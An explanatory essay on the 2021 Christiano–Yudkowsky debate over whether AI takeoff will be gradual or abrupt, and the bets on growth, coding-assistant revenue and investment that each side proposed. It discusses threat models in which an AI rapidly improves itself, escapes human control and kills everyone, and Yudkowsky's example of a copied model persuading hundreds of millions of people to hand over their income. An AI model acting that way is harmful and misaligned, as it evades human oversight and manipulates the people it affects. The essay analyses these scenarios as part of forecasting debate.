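# The 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff and its search for bets

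## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in writing how abruptly artificial intelligence will transform the world. People in their field call the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it *takeoff*. Christiano expected a continuous takeoff, in which slightly weaker systems would have large effects years before very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky thought takeoff might be discontinuous, with AI passing from small effects to overwhelming power without a long stage between. The older names for these views, slow and fast or soft and hard, still appear in most writing about them. Neither man could persuade the other by argument, so they also looked for near-term predictions on which they differed, to test their views against events.

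### The two men and the exchange

Christiano had been a leading researcher at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. In 2021 he left to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) two decades earlier and had spent most of that time warning about advanced AI. By the autumn of 2021 he had lost much of his hope. MIRI reported in its index of the conversations that the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, with almost no progress on alignment and no research idea of his own that seemed likely to change that.

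The disagreement began before 2021. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about *foom*, their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it escapes human control and outpaces competitors. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side of that debate with his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano shared the essay with other alignment researchers in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, where he admitted that he did not feel he understood the fast-takeoff view and hoped someone would explain it.

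Three and a half years later, on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in a chat channel at the request of the researcher Richard Ngo. He typed his objections as he read, for more than four hours. Christiano joined at 10:15 that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. They resumed on 20 September with Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and continued over the following days. Carl Shulman, another researcher, largely sided with Christiano. A last round between Christiano and Yudkowsky ran from 19 October to 27 November. MIRI began publishing the logs in November with very little editing, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger collected them by date in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The debate continued in the comment threads, which produced its only clear pair of odds. In February, Christiano (2022) recorded in *IMO challenge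 bet with Eliezer* that he gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2018) begins his argument in *Takeoff speeds* with the premise that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself. This is close to common knowledge in engineering.

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse.
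2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world. It would bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. People invest wherever it pays. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half that sum, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and enjoy six months of absurd profits.
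4. So large effects come early and grow, and incredibly powerful AI arrives in a world where strange things are already happening.

The claim that a slightly worse AI comes first means almost nothing by itself, because it would be true even if the worse system came only an hour before the better one. Christiano's argument for a gap of years depends on investment. When many well-funded groups are seeking profit, one of them makes each worthwhile improvement about as soon as it becomes possible, and no group is likely to find an enormous gain that all the others overlooked. Christiano granted that a large laboratory can leap ahead on a problem that only a few hobbyists had worked on, and he put AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, in that class. But he argued that AI research would be nothing like a neglected problem by the time it mattered.

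In the chats, Christiano restated the argument in terms of how long an AI system would take to foom. If some system could foom in a day, he said, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to foom.

He also expected AI to follow the pattern of early computers, semiconductors, airplanes, cars and solar panels, which all started small and became important over years of investment. He thought nuclear weapons were the most extreme plausible comparison. AI Impacts, a research project, had searched history for discontinuities, which it measured by how many years of earlier progress an advance delivered at once. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) calls the base rate "extremely low" and finds no convincing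 argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI. Shulman concluded that a sudden leap in algorithms at exactly the time when AI begins to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle".

Bensinger thought we could learn very little about minds from ships and bridges. He argued that an undiscovered algorithm that reasons like a human scientist on modest hardware either exists or doesn't, and that the history of bridge lengths has no bearing on which is true. Cotra answered that the case studies were about people, and how often someone finds a trick that beats everything before it by a wide margin when many resources go into improving something. This is a fair answer, but it makes the inference depend on many AI developers working on the right problem, and Yudkowsky denied that they would.

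### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that precursors would exist but denied that similar technology implies similar impact. He said a precursor with 95% of the technology could have less than 10% of the impact, because technology must first produce cognition and cognition must then produce effects on the world, and either step can be abrupt.

Yudkowsky's main example was humans and chimpanzees. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery humans have but far less than 10% of the effect on their surroundings. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains were general enough to build nuclear plants. Christiano had anticipated this example in the essay, arguing that natural selection did not optimize apes for usefulness, so usefulness could jump when it arose as a by-product. He expected AI developers, who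 aim at usefulness directly, to pursue generality early if it helped. Yudkowsky replied that this difference does not change the central fact that a modest number of genetic changes to something like a chimpanzee produced a mind that could master a vast range of new subjects. Designs with that property therefore exist close to designs that lack it, he argued, and AI developers could come across one too.

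The case shows that such jumps are possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how probable they are, because it is a single case and comes from a process that differs from engineering in the respect Christiano cared about most. Yudkowsky himself offered his scenarios as counterexamples to an inference and warned readers against treating any one of them as his forecast.

Yudkowsky also compared AI to the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. An hour earlier, the pile had been almost but not quite critical. A pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After *n* generations, the neutron population has changed by a factor of *kⁿ*. With *k* = 0.999 it shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size over 10,000 generations, and with *k* = 1.001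 it grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% increase in *k* can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves AI would behave in this way, so mediocre self-improvement might come only a month, or an hour, before great self-improvement.

On 21 September Cotra pressed both men on this with a scale running from a foom that takes two hours to one that takes two years. They agreed that an AI capable of the two-year foom would come before one capable of the two-hour foom, but disagreed about whether it would clearly come *more than two years* before. If it did, the slower foom would finish before the two-hour foom became possible, so the two-hour foom could not take anyone by surprise.

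Both sides used the Wright brothers' airplane as an example, a sign of how little the historical cases could settle. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Flyer flew when previous machines had not, and that the brothers had no earlier prototype that flew at a fifth of the speed. Cotra, speaking for Christiano, replied that the Flyer was a poor prototype and that aircraft changed travel only after decades of further work. On her account, AI has already had its first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and is now in the decades of development that follow. Yudkowsky thought the first flight was still to come. The two sides disagreed about which moment in aviation history corresponds to the present, and neither's reading of that history is wrong.

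Yudkowsky also objected that Christiano's argument only works in a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for truths that someone could discover but that few people yet believe. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky argued that real technologies often come from a neglected part of a large field, as the Wright Flyer did while investors were funding other forms of transport.

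Yudkowsky's other objection was regulation. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is for permission to sell it. An AI that cut the design time to an hour would change almost nothing, and an AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. Weaker systems might therefore have little effect on the economy until one was strong enough to bypass the rules altogether. Christiano listed factories, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as things that AI could improve, and doubted that every jurisdiction would refuse such improvements.

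### Takeoff speed, timelines and alignment

The debate was about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly capabilities and effects grow once powerful AI arrives. Readers often mistake it for a disagreement about *timelines*, or how long until powerful AI arrives, in which Christiano thinks it is far off and Yudkowsky thinks it is near. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes the two questions, and Christiano's 2022 post gave a separate probability for each: 25% for transformative AI by 2040, and 30% for a hard takeoff. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by contrast, argues for an early arrival with a gradual takeoff. One commenter under Christiano's post suggested an innocent reason for the confusion, which was that Christiano seemed to believe in both slow timelines and a smooth takeoff.

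The word "slow" can be misleading. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That progress is continuous but alarmingly fast. Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubled in four years before it ever doubled in one, and he argued that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact *sooner*. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. "Sooner" here means sooner relative to superintelligence, and people who expect a sudden takeoff may also expect superintelligence at an earlier date, in which case the slow view puts AI's large effects at a later date. Yudkowsky was right about the dates, but his objection does not refute Christiano's claim that in a slow takeoff the large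 effects come before superintelligence.

Takeoff speed also does not decide whether people can align AI. Christiano considered the basic danger almost independent of speed. In his view, an AI with different goals is a new competitor for the future, and avoiding that takes deliberate effort however gradually the AI improves. He thought a fast takeoff mainly makes advance preparation more valuable. Yudkowsky tied more of the danger to speed, because an AI that grows strong too quickly leaves nobody time to correct it. Yet he repeated throughout his commentary that everyone would still die if the precursors came first and made their owners rich. On either man's view, smooth progress would have been evidence about takeoff but no reassurance about the outcome.

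### What makes a bet distinguishing

A prediction can help to decide between two views only if it resolves before the outcome in dispute and the people who hold the views give it different probabilities. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky are asked whether an AI company's revenue will more than double next year. Christiano extends the current trend and says 50%. Yudkowsky expects business more or less as usual until the end, so he extends the same trend and also says 50%. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed result, is 0.5/0.5 = 1 whether or not the revenue more than doubles. An onlooker who trusted the two equally beforehand therefore has no reason to trust either one more afterwards, even if the result is striking and each man can explain it with his own view.

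Christiano instead wanted Yudkowsky to name five events that Yudkowsky thought had a 20% chance each and Christiano thought had a 5% chance. Assuming the events are independent, if none happens, the Bayes factor is (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happens, it is about 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. For this to work, each event also needs a measure, a date and a rule for deciding whether it happened, which forecasters call an operationalization.

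Christiano demanded such predictions because a charge in Yudkowsky's commentary had irritated him. Yudkowsky had ended it by saying that people who accept arguments like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, by the language model GPT-3 and by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano, who did not find AlphaGo or GPT-3 especially surprising, opened the live conversation by offering bets on 2025. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants to claim that developments proved them right has to "say something in advance about what you expect to happen". He allowed that their disagreement might have no visible consequences until very late, but he did not think Yudkowsky should then take credit for great predictions. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident statements were about "what happens after it starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere",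 when the turbulence has died down.

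## World economic growth before powerful AI

Christiano predicted that world economic output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. This was his broadest prediction about the world economy and also his test for a slow takeoff.

World output must grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, since the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19. The test compares this with a doubling in one year, which is growth of 100%. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. When Yudkowsky and Christiano compared figures in September 2021, Christiano quoted 3–4% a year since 2010, with 5.5% in 2006–07. In 2004 the economics site Econlib published an estimate that world product had doubled about every fifteen years over the previous century, or 4.7% a year. It also published a model in which the industrial economy was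 still speeding up towards a doubling every six years, or 12% a year, which is well below Christiano's threshold of 19%.

Christiano wins only if output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. Suppose growth runs at 3% for three years and then at 100%. Output more than doubles over the four years, but Christiano loses because the one-year doubling finishes at the same time. Now suppose the growth rate doubles every year, from 6% to 12%, 24% and 48%. Output grows 2.18-fold over those four years without doubling in any single year, so he wins, even though growth in the next year would be 96%. He loses if the rate quadruples every year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%.

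### Why Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky called it "massively overdetermined" that world output would not double over four years before it first doubled in one year, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He needed this condition because he did not expect takeoff to appear in growth statistics at all. Christiano had described the fast scenario as growth accelerating from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, but Yudkowsky replied that this was not his view. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year and then everyone to die within seconds, so no one would ever measure a year of 3,000% growth.

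Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on gross world product until an AI could bypass the economy entirely, partly because he thought world output was among the smoothest series anyone could cite. It adds up more separate things than almost any other statistic, and goods pass through many stages of production, each of which can hold up the rest. If AI did a task at no cost that had used 1% of the world's resources, freeing those resources would produce a one-time gain in output of roughly 1%.

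Yudkowsky's larger argument was about regulation. When he, Christiano and Cotra returned to it a week later, he added the example of a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations. He argued that such a car is almost worthless on existing roads, but a society that could still build new cities could reserve one for these cars and benefit greatly at once. He could imagine output doubling before AGI arrives, though perhaps not in four years, in a similar world with open borders and no legal limits on housing or medical supply, but he did not think we live in that world. He also said that flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because most are unrelated to language.

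Bitcoin was his model for how technology gets past such rules. An earlier digital currency, e-gold, ran into legal trouble, and a version 10% better would have too. Bitcoin succeeded because regulators could not easily stop it.

Christiano answered that nobody, whether they expected a sudden or a gradual takeoff, thought housing and healthcare would lead an explosion in growth. He expected the explosion to begin with computing hardware and the industries that supply it, which he put at hundreds of billions of dollars in 2021. Cotra added that Google already used machine learning to manage the load on its own chips and that nobody had stopped it. Yudkowsky thought that use would soon reach its limit. He also doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he was less sure of this.

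This is a good answer to the claim that the law blocks everything, but to meet the four-year test, the industries that are free to grow must grow enough to double total world output. If they make up 2.5% of world output and everything else keeps growing at 3% a year, they would have to grow 36-fold in four years, or about 2.5-fold each year. If they make up 20%, they need to grow only 5.5-fold over the four years. Christiano expected hardware and software, including their research and manufacture, to reach 10–20% of world output by the time AI takes over the work of improving AI, so his prediction is consistent. It requires a very large computing sector before the final acceleration, and Yudkowsky expected to be dead before there was one. Yudkowsky conceded that if chip production quadrupled from 2.5% of world output, it would look to him like part of a foom, even if total output rose by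 only a tenth.

### The offer of 10% growth

On 14 September, Christiano proposed a lower threshold of "10% growth in a year, before doom", where doom meant human extinction caused by AI. He thought such growth was very likely, but that it might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach unless somebody got GPT-4, which was then unreleased, far ahead of any political opposition and used it to flood Twitter with persuasive support for building houses. This sounded like a disagreement, so Christiano asked whether they had a bet.

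Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that was only recovery, and Christiano agreed. For example, an economy that shrinks from 100 to 93 in a pandemic and returns to 102.3 the next year has grown by 10% that year but is only 2.3% above its old level. The two did not write a rule for this, but a simple one is to compare output with its previous peak. The economist Bryan Caplan used that rule in a later bet with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett. Under the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet* (Caplan 2023), Barnett wins if real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 of shares in an index of American companies against Barnett's $500, so Barnett breaks even if his probability of winning is 20%.

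The other difficulty was harder to fix by rewording the bet. Within a minute of making the offer, Christiano saw it and told Yudkowsky, "you don't get to win until doom". Christiano can collect in any year that output grows by 10%, but until then he can always say that the growth is still to come, and only the end of the world would prove him wrong. Caplan and Barnett avoided this with a deadline, but their bet would not have separated Christiano from Yudkowsky, because someone who expects ordinary growth followed by sudden extinction makes the same forecast as Caplan for every year before the extinction.

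The two men joked about this but also took it seriously. Christiano said they would need some procedure for giving Yudkowsky credit, since by the time events proved him right he would already have all the credit he needed. Yudkowsky said that in some sad scenarios, Christiano declaring him right six months before the end would have a tiny benefit, and Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.

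Even a win for Christiano would have been weaker evidence for his view than it seems. Yudkowsky said that if output grew 10% in a year, clearly because AI had become so widespread, it would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. But he added that his own model did not rule this out, because ordinary machine learning might spread through enough industries to produce such growth while AGI research made no progress. He was offering to concede something if such growth occurred, and he never put a probability on it.

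A week later Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would show up sooner. If the economy must double over four years before the end can begin, he said, Christiano should be able to name the least impressive achievement that cannot come before that doubling. Christiano named prototypes of factories that build factories in under two years. Yudkowsky agreed that if Tesla were gearing up to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mined inputs, chips and solar panels, the world would plainly be the one Christiano described. But he noted that this too could only prove Christiano right. Another suggestion was an AI that passed a properly run Turing test, in which human judges try hard to tell it from a person, without being economically valuable. Christiano ruled that out before the four-year doubling and Yudkowsky ruled it out before the end of the world, so it did not separate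 their predictions either.

### Christiano's offer of 2022

In the thread under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky recalled naming several events he thought more likely in Christiano's universe than in his own, including the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the end. Christiano replied that he saw a 25% chance that, before 2045, the world economy would have four consecutive years of real growth above 10% a year. The accounting would have to seem reasonable to both men, and both would have to feel that automation, rather than something like recovery from a pandemic, had caused the growth.

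This test is easier to meet than the original because four years of 10% growth multiply output by 1.46 rather than 2. Christiano considered a higher threshold but said it would lower his probability, and he expected to learn more from disagreements about more likely events. He would also have given a higher probability without the 2045 deadline, but removing it would have made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

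To let Yudkowsky win early, he proposed to concede once the end looked too close for four years of growth to fit in. He gave two examples:

- Growth reaches 50% in one year after less than 10% in the year before.
- AI that does AI research is clearly about to produce a singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, before rapid growth has had time to occur.

Yudkowsky did not predict a jump straight to 50% growth, though one would at least show that the gradual stage had not happened. His main scenario has no year of 50% growth, so he could be paid only through the judgment about AI research. Christiano would have to make that judgment against his own view and shortly before a catastrophe. Christiano called the arrangement "kind of unsatisfying" because it paid out so late and on somewhat arbitrary conditions.

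Yudkowsky gave no probability to compare with Christiano's 25%, so we can't calculate how strongly either outcome would favour one of them. If he had said 5%, four years of fast growth would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 5. Reaching 2045 without such a period would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.3 (0.95/0.75), after a wait of more than twenty years.

### Paying the pessimist first

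Two people can bet on the end of the world by having the optimist pay at the start and the pessimist pay back more if the world still exists on an agreed date. Yudkowsky had already made such a bet with Caplan in January 2017, and Caplan (2017) published the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human interests ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control.

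It is tempting to read a probability off these numbers. Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain and gives back $200 if the world survives, so he breaks even if survival has a probability of one half. But thirteen years separate the two payments. Let *p* be the probability of the end, *T* the number of years, and *r* the yearly real rate at which he would trade money now for money later if he were sure the world would last. He breaks even when

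100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)^*T*, which gives *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2.

The table gives this break-even probability for the 2017 bet and for a bet on the same pattern that lasts four years.

| Real rate *r* | Thirteen years | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | below zero | 27% |

At a rate of about 5.5%, the thirteen-year bet is worth taking simply as a loan, even for someone certain that the world will survive. Caplan said this himself and described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

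The probability of doom may not matter to someone in Caplan's position. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, the end of the world would destroy his savings as well as cancel Yudkowsky's debt, so he only has to compare what the bet and the savings would pay if the world survives. The probability is also irrelevant to anyone on Yudkowsky's side of the bet who can get an ordinary loan at a lower interest rate. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his own mortgage if the world ended. He thought the point might be to put two prominent people on record. Another commenter noted that Caplan was also taking the risk that Yudkowsky would not pay.

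Yudkowsky warned against reading much into his bet with Caplan. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so Yudkowsky proposed this one half in jest to make Caplan's record count in favour of the world's survival. He wrote that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", though he allowed that people might infer something from his choice of 2030. In the September chat, Cotra cited the bet as a sign that he had strong views about timing, and spoke of a more than two-thirds chance of doom by 2030. Bensinger later added a note that Yudkowsky had made no such prediction. Even ignoring interest, the bet's terms imply only a one-half chance.

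A shorter loan is better evidence of the borrower's beliefs, because interest has less time to build up. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a repeat of the bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The loan lasts less than four years, so its real interest rate is more than 19% a year. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year should accept only if they put the chance of the end at about 39% or higher. Unless Colbourn badly needed the cash or also had motives other than money, his acceptance is considerably stronger evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's was.

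Economy-wide interest rates should carry similar information. If savers generally expected a 50% chance of extinction within thirteen years, they would want about 5.5 percentage points more interest per year to put off spending. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that real rates should rise if people expected either extinction on that scale or explosive growth from aligned AI. They concluded from the low rates of the time that investors thought transformative AI would not arrive within ten years. Because both prospects raise rates, a rise would be evidence against people who expect neither, but it would not show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right.

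A bet on growth could also use prepayment, with Christiano paying Yudkowsky now and collecting a multiple if output ever doubles over four years and both are alive to settle. That would solve the problem of money. But the two were mainly contesting whose judgment other people should trust, and onlookers cannot sensibly grant Yudkowsky that trust before they see the result. The bet with Caplan also settles a different question. If the economy doubled gradually over four years and AI then killed everyone in 2029, Yudkowsky would have been right about extinction and Christiano right about takeoff.

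### Where the question stands in late 2026

World output has not doubled within a four-year period, let alone within one year. At 3% a year, it grows by less than 13% in four years. Christiano expected growth to accelerate at some unspecified later date, and Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until powerful AI arrived, so the figures since 2021 were likely under both views.

Christiano's 2022 offer could not come out in his favour before the end of 2030, because the first possible run of four fast years is 2027 to 2030. Barring a catastrophe, it could not fail until growth for 2041 had come in below 10%, because a run that began after 2041 would not be complete before 2045.

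AI systems have become far more capable since the debate while world growth has stayed near 3%, which could in time become evidence for Yudkowsky. When Christiano and colleagues discussed in the 2021 chats what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world, his first answer was a large mismatch between what AI looks technically able to do and what it actually does. He added that turning this into a measurable question would take a lot of work, which they did not do. Such a mismatch would also be expected in the early years of a technology that spreads slowly, as Christiano thought most technologies do. The income and spending of AI companies have grown much faster than world output, and the two men considered those as separate bets.

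## Income from coding assistants, AI investment and Nvidia's lead

Company accounts looked like a better subject for a bet than world output, because AI could change them within a few years. Christiano thought they were also evidence about takeoff. When he and Yudkowsky talked on 14 September 2021, he argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should be appearing out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky again blamed regulation for their absence. He said the company that ended the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would approve the car only a few years after everyone was dead. A fair test therefore needed a lightly regulated product, such as software that writes software.

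### Codex and the income of coding assistants

OpenAI had opened Codex, a language model trained to write computer code, to outside developers the month before. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. He doubted that any assistant already on the market could have written the asteroid game in OpenAI's demonstration, even with the same amount of rigging. Christiano agreed that the demonstration was radically better than anything before it, but thought Codex was still not useful and offered to bet on that. Yudkowsky had not tried Codex and knew only that some people on the forum Hacker News liked it.

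Christiano's view predicted a weak first version. He expected such models to become more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or year of research. On that view, a jump could happen only if nobody built a first version until it would already be a very big deal, and Codex appeared well before that point.

Christiano roughly forecast that income from coding assistants would ramp up quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky's position sounded to him like "who knows, could be anything", and he thought anyone who believed that should be surprised each time the boring thing happened. Yudkowsky replied that he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. He said he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano took his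 own forecast and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that".

Christiano wanted an over/under bet instead, in which the two choose a figure and one of them wins if income ends above it. He doubted that he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky by a product that failed to earn money. What would surprise him was a big jump in value. Some invented probabilities for Codex income in 2026 show the difference:

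| Income in 2026 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 35% | 40% | 1.1 for Yudkowsky |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 50% | 20% | 2.5 for Christiano |
| Over $1 billion | 15% | 40% | 2.7 for Yudkowsky |

A bet on "anything else" combines the first and last rows, which together get 50% from Christiano and 80% from Yudkowsky. If Codex stagnated, Yudkowsky would win and gain a factor of 1.6, although the two had hardly differed about stagnation. An over/under bet at $1 billion isolates the last row, where they differ, but Yudkowsky would have had to give a probability for it. He said that if he bet on any product taking a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated one such as Codex or romantic chatbots, but added that betting on the future at all was a hard sell.

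Yudkowsky then proposed ignoring stagnation. Christiano would win if income rose along a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier, but Yudkowsky asked how they could quantify that. Christiano thought the test was a bit unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers take time to adopt a tool, which could smooth out the income from a model that had improved suddenly.

Yudkowsky also objected that a seller's income differs from the gains from trade, meaning the total benefit to buyers and sellers. A company with no competitors might charge $5,000 a year for an assistant that saves each programmer $10,000 a year. If three companies sell nearly identical assistants, competition might push the price down to $500, cutting income by nine-tenths while the benefit stays the same. If all three then offer a new version that saves $30,000, the price may hardly move. Income could therefore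 stay flat through the kind of leap that Yudkowsky thought possible.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to defining smoothness after MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November. In the comments under *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow more like twofold a year than tenfold. Specifically, he expected most of the total growth, measured on a log scale, to occur in years when the value less than tripled.

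Suppose a product's income doubles each year for three years and then grows tenfold in the fourth, for an 80-fold rise overall. The tenfold year supplies log 10 / log 80, or about 53% of the growth, so the product fails the test. If income grows only sixfold in the last year, the total rise is 48-fold and that year supplies 46%, so the product passes. The test therefore allows an occasional dramatic year as long as quieter years supply most of the growth. Christiano was not very sure where the dividing line should lie, and he put threefold at about the 60th percentile of his guesses.

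Yudkowsky thought the adoption of machine translation could jump sharply. He was much less sure that anyone could keep competitors out and charge high prices for it, and he asked whether Christiano expected the number of users to rise gradually too. Christiano expected the value added to follow a pattern similar to revenue's, but he warned that counts of users or translated words depend heavily on the counting method.

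AI's economic value is no easier to measure than its number of users. Another commenter in the same thread, Lone Pine, forecast that a reputable institute would publish a particular estimate of AI's contribution to the world economy by 2026. Matthew Barnett replied with a 2019 article citing an estimate from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI had contributed $2 trillion to world output in 2018. That was over 2% of the total and four times the share in Lone Pine's forecast. A bet based on published estimates of value might therefore have been decided before it was made.

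Income is also hard to predict at the start of a product's life. The commenter Vaniver observed that revenue from language models was zero for years and then began soon after GPT-3, and that smooth improvement on a standard test of text prediction had given no reason to expect this. Barnett answered that every product has such a moment, and that revenue could still grow continuously afterwards. He is right that a first sale is weak evidence of a discontinuity, but Vaniver's point still matters for predicting when the first sale will come.

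Christiano thought some leaps from zero were compatible with his view. He would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year developing a technology and its profit then went from nothing to $1 billion a year, because they could probably have sold a cruder version earlier but might not have bothered. He thought it would be crazy for somebody to spend $1 billion and then bring in $100 billion a year. This is a better statement of his view than the income forecast, because it compares what a product earns with what its makers had already spent.

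Christiano's forecast can still be compared with actual income as an illustration. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $80 million in 2024, $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. Nobody accepted a bet on these numbers, and Christiano introduced them with "maybe something like". He also did not specify a starting year. OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models in 2023 and reused the name for a coding agent in 2025, so the nearest comparison is with coding assistants in general.

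Coding assistants earned far more than the forecast allowed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that GitHub Copilot, an assistant first built on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Press reports at the time of the purchase put GitHub's revenue at $200–300 million a year. In November 2025 Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, announced annualized revenue of more than $1 billion. Anthropic reported that its coding agent Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue the same month, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026.

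Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds a growing company's actual income for the year. Even so, single products had annualized revenue of roughly three times Christiano's figure in 2024, six times in 2025 and eight times in early 2026. Income would have had to triple each year, rather than double, to grow from $10 million to $2.5 billion in five years.

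This counts against Christiano's sense of how fast the income would grow, and he had said that a miss in this direction would surprise him. It weakens his case for a continuous takeoff much less. Coding assistants were already earning hundreds of millions of dollars before Claude Code existed, and Anthropic had spent billions on its models by the time Claude Code earned its first billion. That is close to the case he had said would not surprise him much, and far from the one he called crazy.

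Yudkowsky gains a little, because he had said a massive leap was possible. But he had also said stagnation was possible, and the leap he described would come within two years. In the invented table, income above $1 billion favours him by 2.7 only because the table assigns him a 40% probability that he never stated. He had also allowed for large AI income in general. When Christiano asked whether it would surprise him if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years without any crazy AGI, he said "mildly", and pictured a much better Codex alongside a hundred-billion-dollar industry in romantic chatbots.

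### Investment on the way to takeoff

Christiano's forecast for spending was bolder. In 2021 he put research and development (R&D) on computer hardware at around $100 billion a year and AI R&D at more like $10 billion. He expected spending to reach something like trillions before takeoff. By then, he thought, Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and soaring company valuations would fund new chips and computer clusters. Investors would largely be hoping for future profit, though he thought AI revenues would probably be in the trillions too.

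Investment mattered to Christiano because it would make it hard for anyone to leap ahead. DeepMind had overtaken hobbyists' Go programs, but he argued that a newcomer could not do the same to an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky asked why it had to be trillions, since hundreds of billions already made it hard to produce a chip with 50% better transistors before TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker. Christiano agreed that hundreds of billions would make it hard to pull ahead, but said somebody still might.

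He also said that "jumping from $100B of R&D ever to $1T in a single year" would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Such a jump would mean that the industry had been investing far less than it could. A new method could then receive ten times the resources of all earlier work within months, and its abilities might change just as abruptly. If developers are already spending nearly all they can, nobody can scale up a new method so suddenly.

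At first the two seemed to disagree about AI investment. Yudkowsky said that trillions in investment, with revenues to match, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI could make huge profits that governments could not effectively block, as Bitcoin had. He gave an example, which he said was not his main prediction, in which a copied version of GPT-5 talks hundreds of millions of people into giving away much of their income, and investors pour money into building more systems like it. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky thought AI investment was not already rising rapidly. He thought the industry could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by redirecting the R&D that technology companies already did.

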